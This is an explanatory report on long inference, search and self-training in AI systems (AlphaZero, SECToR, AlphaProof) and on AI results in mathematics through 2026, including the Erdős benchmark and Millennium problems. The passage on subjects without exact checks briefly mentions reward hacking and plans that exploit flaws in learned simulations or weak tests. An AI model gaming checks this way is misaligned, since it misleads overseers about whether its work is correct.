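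The rate of 15 comes from a small game that these programs learned to play perfectly. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) reports that other researchers found similar gains from training computation in Connect Four and Pentago. MIRI's average for language models is surprisingly close to 15, at a factor of about 25 in computation when answering for each factor of ten in training.

If language models behave like these game programs, the main value of a very long run may be the training data it produces. A problem that one model solves after a long search becomes an example for the next model, which can then solve it with little computation and use its own search on something harder. Developers already do part of this when they train new models on reasoning chains that reached the right answer.

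### A small demonstration in language

The general loop is to reason at length, keep the answers that pass a check, train the model to produce them directly, and move on to harder problems. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning is a Policy Improvement Operator*, Zhang and Parkes (2023) tried this on addition with a method called SECToR. They first taught a language model of 582 million parameters to add numbers of up to six digits, both by answering at once and by writing out a step that adds the last digits and leaves a shorter problem. After this training, the model could write the step for seven-digit numbers almost perfectly but was still poor at answering those problems at once.

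From that point on, the model produced all its own training data. It repeatedly shortened each new sum by one digit, guessing the answer each time, and took a majority vote over five guesses. It then solved the same sum with the two numbers swapped. If the answers differed, the program discarded both. Otherwise, the model trained on giving the answer directly, until it was accurate enough to start on numbers one digit longer.

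The check matters because mistakes in one round become training data for later rounds. Zhang and Parkes call this "error avalanching" and say that it had stopped earlier attempts at self-training within a few steps. Their model completed 22 rounds. It could then add numbers of up to 29 digits with 98% to 100% accuracy without reasoning first, but its accuracy fell to 52% at 32 digits and to zero at 35 or more.

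The model learned to do something its examples had never shown, without any outside check on its answers. But people had taught it the written method, which works the same way at any length, and a separate program decided when to move on. Zhang and Parkes say the result is far from showing that models can teach themselves in general.

### What takes the place of the rules of Go

A Go program can compute the exact board position after any move, and the rules determine who won. Self-play also provides endless opponents at the right level. Other subjects have only less complete substitutes for these.

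Formal proof comes closest. *Olympiad-level formal mathematical reasoning with reinforcement learning* (Hubert, Mehta and colleagues, 2025) describes AlphaProof, DeepMind's version of AlphaZero for mathematics. In place of a board position, AlphaProof has the state of a proof in the formal language Lean, a list of what is known and what remains to be shown. A move is a line of text that applies a proof technique, and Lean either rejects it or returns the new state. AlphaProof loses one point for each step, which encourages short proofs.

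AlphaProof's training began with imitation. Its network, a transformer with 3 billion parameters, first learned to predict 300 billion tokens of code and mathematics, then to reproduce 300,000 steps from proofs that people had written in Lean. Proving a theorem involves no opponent to practice against, so the researchers needed another source of practice. A language model translated about a million ordinary problems into some 80 million formal statements, which AlphaProof tried to prove or disprove. Even mistranslated statements were useful, because Lean could still check proofs of them.

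As in Hex, training reduced the amount of search needed. The final network solved about 30% of past problems from the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO) with 300 simulations per problem. Earlier versions couldn't reach that level even with far more search. For hard problems, AlphaProof could also train while answering. It generated many variants of the problem, such as simpler or more general ones, and practised on those. The table gives computation as time on one TPU, a Google AI chip, and leaves out IMO geometry problems.

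| Method and computation per problem | Past IMO problems | Putnam problems (university contest) |
|---|---|---|
| Search, 2 minutes | 33.2% | 27.9% |
| Search, 12 hours | 43.7% | 39.4% |
| Training on variants, 50 days | 53.9% | 45.5% |
| Training on variants, 500 days | 58.3% | 56.1% |

Hubert and colleagues argue that training on variants solves problems that search alone can't. On the IMO problems, search added about 4 points for each tenfold increase in computation, and going from 12 hours of search to 500 days of training added about 5 points. The advantage of training is clear only if search was about to level off, and the published results don't include a 500-day search for comparison.

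At the 2024 IMO, AlphaProof solved three of the six problems, including one that only five contestants solved. Together with AlphaGeometry 2, a separate program for geometry, it scored 28 of 42 points, one short of a gold medal. People translated the problems into Lean, and each of AlphaProof's solutions took two to three days, much longer than contestants get. AlphaProof fell short of the best students, even though its method had far exceeded human ability in Go. Text gives far more options at each step than a board game does, a difficulty DeepSeek also faced when it tried tree search. Hubert and colleagues also point out that contest problems draw on a fixed set of concepts, while research often requires new ones.

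Code has an exact simulator because running a program shows what it does. Some coding tasks also have an exact score. Hubert and colleagues report that the AlphaZero family has found more efficient algorithms for sorting and matrix multiplication. In both cases, a program can check the result and count the operations. Ordinary software has only its tests, so training on every program that passes them will include incorrect programs that the tests fail to catch.

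In empirical science, checking an idea means running an experiment. AlphaGo Zero played 29 million games in its 40-day run, about eight per second. A laboratory that ran 100 experiments a day would need almost 800 years to run that many. A program can search in a learned simulation instead, but the search may find a plan that works only because the simulation is wrong. Zhang and Parkes note that MuZero, a later DeepMind program that learned its own model of each game, had to keep playing the real game during training to correct that model.

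Judgements about essays, arguments or policies usually can't be checked against a clear result, such as who won a game. Training has to rely on a person's opinion or a learned score instead, which leaves it open to reward hacking. A policy's results might take 20 years to appear, and even then there would be no way to see what would have happened without it.

### When checking is easier than producing

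The loop works best when checking an answer is much easier and more reliable than producing it. Lean can take moments to verify a proof that took days to find. But proving that a Go move is the best one is about as hard as finding it, because the proof requires examining the alternatives. AlphaGo Zero learned from the result of each game instead, and over many games the better moves won more often. A check can therefore be useful if it compares two attempts, even when no one knows the best answer. For example, it can time two programs that produce the same correct output.

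A Go game always has a winner to learn from, but a theorem the model never proves gives it no successful attempt to learn from, as in RLVR. One way to address this is to train the model on easier variants of the theorem, as AlphaProof does, because the model can sometimes prove those.

### Where the positions differ

Some researchers hold that search is enough to carry a model past human level wherever a program can check the answer. In principle, this is true even without training. Monte Carlo tree search approaches perfect play as the number of simulations grows without limit, and a program that tried every possible Lean text in turn would eventually find any proof that exists. In practice, AlphaGo's search over imitation networks played well below Fan Hui's level, and the DeepMind programs that surpassed the best players also trained on self-play. Go is therefore much stronger evidence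 for search combined with training than for search over a fixed imitator.

The opposing view is that search can only rework what people have already written. A reader commenting on *Planning in LLMs*, a forum essay comparing AlphaGo with language models, asks where the improvement would come from. The rules of Go contain everything there is to know about the game, so a program can generate new data just by computing. A language model that trains on its own reasoning gets no new data about the outside world and only "gets to see what it already thinks at greater length".

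This objection is much stronger for facts than for mathematics. Reasoning alone can't reliably reveal how a new drug affects the liver if nothing in the training data bears on it. But a set of axioms already implies all its theorems, and mathematicians have proved only some of them. Working out others could take a model beyond what anyone knows, even if each step is familiar. The commenter also suggests that a model could gain facts by building a large tree of arguments, finding the uncertain premise that would change the conclusion most, and asking a person about it.

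Silver and Sutton (2025), in *Welcome to the Era of Experience*, expect agents to gain superhuman abilities mainly by acting and learning from the results, rather than from human data. Crouse (2025), in *Is 'The Era of Experience' Upon Us?*, quotes them as saying that AI is quickly nearing the limit of what it can extract from human data in mathematics, coding and science. Silver and Sutton think reasoning for longer matters less than having real results to learn from.

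Silver, who led the work on AlphaGo and AlphaGo Zero, has since founded Ineffable Intelligence. Its investors Huang and Lin, in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, describe the plan as "No pre-training. No imitation." AlphaGo Zero is a good precedent for this in a game with simple rules. AlphaProof, which Silver also worked on, is a weaker precedent because it began with 300 billion tokens of mostly human material. Without that material, a network writing random text would almost never produce a valid proof, so there would be almost nothing for training to reinforce.

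LeCun, who argued that errors compound as a model writes, rejects language models as a basis for human-level intelligence. He thinks text captures too little of how the physical world works. He wants machines to learn from observation, such as video, to predict the effects of their actions, and then plan with those predictions. That planning is a kind of search, so he disagrees with the others mainly about what a system should search over. AlphaProof is evidence against extending his view to formal mathematics, where Lean returns the result of every step. It has little bearing on robots or laboratory work, where a model has to predict the results.

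## Have long-inference models exceeded human experts so far?

Whether a model has exceeded human experts depends on which people it is compared with and how much time they get. The standard could be a typical person, the best specialists given a few hours, or everyone who has ever worked on a problem. Solving an open problem meets the last standard, but only for that problem, and the same model may fail at most of what specialists do. The best mathematicians have failed for decades to solve some open problems, while other problems have had little attention.

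In mathematics, o1 had already passed the typical person in 2024, when it scored 93% on the AIME with many samples per problem.

### Contests against the clock

In July 2025, OpenAI tested an experimental model on the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims a breakthrough in LLM reasoning on complex math problems* (2025), the model worked without tools in two 4.5-hour sessions, the same time the students had, and wrote its proofs in ordinary language. Former medallists graded the proofs. The model solved five of the six problems and earned 35 of 42 points, a gold-medal score, although no independent party had confirmed the result at the time. About one contestant in twelve wins gold at the olympiad, so this score put the model among the best students but not ahead of all of them.

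Long inference probably contributed a lot to this result. Noam Brown said the model thought for hours, and a colleague said it had received very little training specific to the olympiad. OpenAI did not explain its technique, so outsiders can't tell whether the model wrote one long chain of reasoning per problem or chose among many.

A system from the same line of training narrowly lost to a person in a heuristic programming contest, which scores programs on the quality of the solutions they find. In September 2025, OpenAI announced that its models had solved all 12 problems within the five-hour limit at the world finals of the ICPC, a programming contest for university teams. The best human team solved 11.

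### Hard problems with known answers

FrontierMath is harder than student contests. Epoch AI reported when it launched the benchmark that models solved less than 2% of the problems. Tier 4, the hardest level, followed in July 2025, and the best model at the time scored about 5% on its 50 problems. Epoch AI later corrected errors in 42% of all FrontierMath problems, which left 43 in Tier 4. According to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026), GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected set in September 2026 and then solved the one problem that no AI had solved. Epoch AI declared Tier 4 saturated.

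Specialists wrote these problems in their own fields. Probably no single mathematician could solve them all, so Astra plausibly meets Cunningham's strong standard, which compares a model with the best individual over a whole set of questions. Astra can't meet the super-strong standard on such a test, because somebody already knew each answer. Scoring is also based on final answers, not proofs.

First Proof tests proofs directly. Its problems come from mathematicians' own research, and the contributors had solved them but never published the solutions. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) describes the first round, in February, when entrants had a week to solve ten problems with their models. OpenAI's *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) notes that at least a couple of these problems had been open for years before the contributors solved them, and that proofs were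 hard to verify without expert review.

In the second round, the organisers ran four AI systems themselves and had 30 referees review 39 submissions without knowing who or what had written them. Seven of the ten problems received at least one passing grade. This count combines the results of all four systems, so any single system may not have solved all seven.

### Sixty-eight open problems

The Hungarian mathematician Paul Erdős left hundreds of unsolved problems when he died in 1996, and they have become the main informal test of whether AI can do new mathematics. Early claims were unreliable. eWeek's *OpenAI’s Model Solves 80-Year-Old Math Problem* reports that in October 2025 an OpenAI vice president credited GPT-5 with solving ten of them, when it had only found solutions already in the literature.

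A correct solution reveals little about how often a model succeeds. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Thomas Bloom cite the mathematician Terence Tao's complaint that AI developers announce successes but not failures, and often leave out the cost and the amount of human guidance. They built a benchmark to supply this information. Bloom, who runs a website listing 1,217 Erdős problems, chose the hardest and most interesting of the 652 that remained open in August 2026. He included a problem only if a person's solution to it would be worth a paper in a high-level journal. The resulting benchmark has 68 conjectures, each of which a model must prove or disprove in Lean.

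Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) reports results for five models that each attempted the 68 conjectures once, with $300 and 72 hours per attempt and no human guidance. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the conjectures, and GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-5.5, Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Fable 5 solved none.

Epoch AI then gave Astra more attempts, often with larger budgets. Across all its attempts, it solved five:

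| Problem | Outcome | Successful attempts | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1: sets of numbers whose sums all differ | Disproved | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 74: colouring networks that are almost two-colourable | Disproved | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126: primes that divide sums of pairs | Proved | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 548: trees inside dense networks | Proved | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571: how many links a network can have without containing a given pattern | Proved | 1 of 3 | $617 |

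All the attempts cost over $220,000, or about $44,000 per solved problem, compared with roughly $10,000 in the benchmark run. Astra made 172 further attempts at 56 of the other conjectures, about three each, and solved none. That is too few to show that the model can't solve them, because a problem it solves 20% of the time would go unsolved in three attempts about half the time.

The scores may understate mathematical ability, because a model has to translate its whole argument into Lean within the budget. When an OpenAI model disproved Erdős's unit-distance conjecture earlier in the year, the written proof took 18 pages. The later Lean version took 1.2 million lines, mainly because it had to derive a deep result that the paper could cite.

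The list of solved problems grew quickly. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026), people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68 problems by 29 October, many of them in a single release of proofs by OpenAI.

### What was new in two of the solutions

Problem 1 was probably the oldest Erdős problem still open. It dates from 1931, when Erdős was 18, and he called it perhaps his first serious problem. The problem is to determine how small N can be if we choose n different whole numbers between 1 and N so that no two subsets have the same sum.

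Starting at 1 and doubling each time works. For n = 4, this gives 1, 2, 4 and 8, whose 16 subsets have 16 different sums, so N = 8 is enough. But N = 7 is also enough, because the subsets of 3, 5, 6 and 7 have 16 different sums too. In general, N has to be at least about 2ⁿ / n, because the 2ⁿ subsets must all have different sums and no sum can exceed n × N. Erdős and Leo Moser later raised this lower bound to a constant multiple of 2ⁿ / √n.

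Erdős conjectured that N can never fall below some fixed fraction of 2ⁿ. Doubling gives a fraction of 1/2, and the best earlier construction, from 1998, lowered it to 0.22002. Astra disproved the conjecture by showing that for any fixed fraction, however small, there is a set with distinct sums whose largest number is below that fraction of 2ⁿ.

Its proof uses linear algebra to build ever larger square tables of fractions whose determinants shrink towards zero, then turns these tables into sets of numbers. The proof doesn't show how many numbers a set needs to get below a given fraction, though Adamczewski and Bloom expect someone could extract this with a little more work. While trying to understand the argument, Bloom found it more natural to restate it in terms of lattices, which are regular grids of points.

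The new idea in problem 548 is short enough to give almost in full. A network is a set of points with links between some pairs, and a tree is a connected network without loops. Erdős and Vera Sós conjectured in 1962 that if the points in a network have more than k − 2 links on average, the network contains every tree with k points.

Astra's proof puts the n points in every possible order and, for each order, counts the links from the first point to the others. With m links in the network, the total is 2m(n − 1)!. By induction, this total is at most (k − 2)n! if some tree is missing. Dividing by (n − 1)! gives 2m ≤ (k − 2)n, so the average number of links per point is at most k − 2. A network with a higher average therefore can't be missing a tree. Mathematicians had proved many special cases over six decades without finding this counting argument.

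### Results from OpenAI's own tests

On 20 May 2026, OpenAI announced that one of its models had disproved the unit-distance conjecture, which concerns how many pairs among n points in a plane can be exactly one unit apart. The model found the disproof during a test on a collection of Erdős problems. This claim is among the best confirmed because it has a formal proof and a specialist has judged it favourably. Bloom had criticised using Erdős problems to measure AI because many of those that models solved were obscure and needed only small changes to known methods. But he regards the unit-distance result and two other AI solutions as a turning point because those problems were famous and many papers had been written about them.

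On 1 August, OpenAI published *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science*, a selection of results that each solved or made substantial progress on a long-standing problem. In *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*, Zvi quotes the company's estimate that the tokens needed to find all ten would cost about $2,000 at GPT-5.6 Sol's prices. This apparently excludes failed attempts at other problems. People and the model prepared the manuscripts together, and the model then translated results into formal proofs.

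On 6 October, OpenAI published a much larger set of results from an unreleased model. It had given the model about 4,000 problems, and it released 722 manuscripts in 372 groups of related results. Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model* reports that the average result took the equivalent of about three hours of thinking in ChatGPT Pro. If each group answered one of the problems, the model succeeded on about 9% of the 4,000. But OpenAI published only the results it judged significant enough, so the real rate is unclear.

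Outside confirmation of these manuscripts is patchy. Techno-Science's *An AI produces 719 novel mathematical proofs* (2026) reports that about 42% of the main results have a Lean proof. The day after the release, OpenAI withdrew three manuscripts because of a sign error and revised fourteen others. Engadget's *OpenAI just posted hundreds more results on major math problems* states that an independent advisory group of mathematicians confirmed the results, but International Business Times' *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs* reports that the group had not endorsed them.

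### Navier–Stokes

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how liquids and gases flow. One of the seven Millennium Prize Problems, for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each, is to determine whether a three-dimensional flow that starts smooth always stays smooth. On 8 September, OpenAI announced a proof that it doesn't. In the proof, a smooth external force stirs a fluid that is initially at rest, and the fluid's speed grows without limit in a finite time.

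*Finite Time Blowup for Navier–Stokes*, OpenAI's paper, explains that the difficulty is to keep the outside force smooth up to the moment of breakdown. Without that requirement, it is easy to write down a flow that reaches infinite speed and define the force as whatever the equations require. The paper builds a vortex that gets thinner and faster. With time τ left, the volume of its core shrinks like τ^(3/2 − h) and its highest speeds grow like τ^(−1/2 − h), where h is a positive number below 1/100. The core's kinetic energy scales as volume times speed squared, or τ^(1/2 − 3h), so it falls to zero even as the speed grows without limit. The flow around the core would still need an infinite push from outside. The paper replaces this push with small, rapid pulses in the fluid, which carry momentum to where it is needed.

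According to *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026), OpenAI ran about 10,000 agents at the same time rather than one long chain of thought. The agents could run code and had access to a stored copy of the internet. They found the proof after 88 hours and about 130 billion output tokens, or roughly 13 million per agent. Astra needed another 17 hours to write and check the Lean version.

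People also steered the work. OpenAI's staff started agents on all the open Millennium problems and some easier problems. After about 100 agents solved a related question about fluids without viscosity, the staff moved agents from the other Millennium problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. The staff also passed useful ideas from each group of agents to the others, and partway through they switched to a further-trained version of the model.

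OpenAI began this effort after hearing a rumour that someone had solved two Millennium problems. The rumour turned out to be about Levent Alpöge of Anthropic and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University, who had a result on the equations without viscosity but with an outside force. OpenAI acknowledges that they got that result first and denies having seen their work before its release. It can't rule out that de-identified data from their use of its products helped train its models. Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026) describes the resulting question of whether researchers can safely use AI companies' tools for unpublished work.

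Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that the Lean check gave mathematicians confidence in the Navier–Stokes proof. But Lean confirms only that a proof establishes the statement written in the file, so someone still has to check that this statement is the intended problem. Hindustan Times' *OpenAI’s approach to mathematics does not add up* describes a study from 6 October in which a team led by Anders Hansen of the University of Cambridge found that the Lean proof does not match the written paper. Hansen thinks the Lean code does solve the problem, and OpenAI says its models may have produced two different proofs.

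### Yang–Mills and the Riemann hypothesis

On 26 October, OpenAI claimed to have solved half of another Millennium problem. Physicists use Yang–Mills theory to describe three of the four fundamental forces, and the first half of the problem is to prove that the theory is mathematically sound. OpenAI asked five outside physicists to assess its model's proof. Mint's *AI has proved that a theory underpinning fundamental physics is trustworthy* reports that on 10 November they said they were satisfied, having checked that the Lean statement matched the problem. They published about a million lines of Lean code but not the 1,147-page written proof, which they don't claim to fully understand.

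The proof builds on work that Tadeusz Balaban did in the 1980s. Edward Witten, who helped write the official problem statement, sees no such foundation for the second half of the problem, known as the mass gap. He guesses that its solution is far off. He believes that ten mathematicians like Balaban would have finished the first half by the 1990s. If he is right, the model exceeded what the field had done partly because few people had continued Balaban's work.

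On 20 November, Alpöge posted a claimed proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. According to Hindustan Times' *With AI, scientists may solve their hardest problems faster*, he chose the approach and steered towards a simpler version of the problem that he understood, and Claude then supplied key steps. Alpöge says he is not yet an expert on those parts. The mathematician James Maynard put the chance that the proof is correct at 98% or 99%.

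Reports differ on how far outsiders had checked the proof of the Riemann hypothesis. Hindustan Times' *Prime-number puzzle & fluid equations*, from 22 November, says that specialists in computer-checked mathematics had certified it. The article of 25 November says that nobody outside the team had yet reported confirming that the formal statement matches the Riemann hypothesis. Both could be true if the specialists checked only the code. On the same day as the Riemann proof, Alpöge and Buckmaster claimed to have proved that a fluid can reach infinite speed with no outside force, but they had not yet released a numerical certificate on which their proof depends.

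### How much of this is long inference?

These results depend on long reasoning to different degrees:

| Result | What else contributed |
|---|---|
| 2025 mathematics olympiad | No tools, but an undisclosed technique |
| Epoch AI's Erdős benchmark | Lean's feedback, code, a computer algebra system, subagents and an offline library of papers |
| OpenAI's October manuscripts | For nearly all of them, one prompt to one agent, by OpenAI's account; human selection of the problems and results |
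| Navier–Stokes | Thousands of agents, web pages, code, human steering and further training midway |
| Riemann hypothesis | A mathematician's choice of approach |

OpenAI's October release would be the best evidence that one agent can solve open problems just by reasoning for a few hours, but the company has not made the model or the prompts public. According to Engadget, Andrew Sutherland, a mathematician at MIT, told *Scientific American* that such claims should count as unverified until other people can replicate them.

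Epoch AI's benchmark is easier to interpret because its rules and code are public. A larger budget helped on some problems, since four of Astra's successful attempts cost more than $300. But budget alone wasn't enough. Astra succeeded in all ten of its attempts at problems 74 and 126, each for under $300, while the other four models failed at both. Astra's tokens cost about twice as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, so Sol could write about twice as much for the same money. The extra tools may have mattered less, because on a related set of open conjectures, a basic agent was as accurate as one with subagents and the library of papers.

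None of these tests gave mathematicians the same problems and budget as the model. They compare a model's few days of work with what the field had achieved by then, which for problem 1 reflects 95 years of occasional effort.

### Research without a fixed question

Most research doesn't start with a precise statement that a program can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions behind two unpublished papers for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference. The agents did all the engineering, but the original authors rejected both resulting papers. Repeating one case with GPT-5.6 Sol produced a similar result. The study covered only two cases, and the judges had their own answers to the same questions, so they were well informed but perhaps not neutral. The models were also older than those that produced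 the autumn's mathematical results.

OpenAI's own research agents were succeeding at about a third of four-to-eight-hour tasks by October, but *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* (Help Net Security, 2026) reports that more than half of the successes at that length needed a person to intervene. If that proportion held in October, the agents finished fewer than one in five such tasks without help.

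In laboratory science, it can be hard to separate a model's contribution from what people told it. *Anthropic says Claude AI helped discover novel enzyme system* (Reuters, 2026) reported the company's claim on 23 September. *Did Anthropic's AI really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (The New York Times, 2026) reported that a research group in Copenhagen objected that it had studied the system for four years and had shared its findings with Claude. If the group is right, the discovery is poor evidence that a model can exceed experts, because the experts supplied part of it. A proof checker can't settle a dispute about who found what first.

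Even in mathematics, nearly all the successes began with a question that a person asked. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that their benchmark measures the ability to solve problems, not to find them. They quote the mathematician Daniel Litt, who says that in his own work, discovering the right statement is often much harder than proving it.
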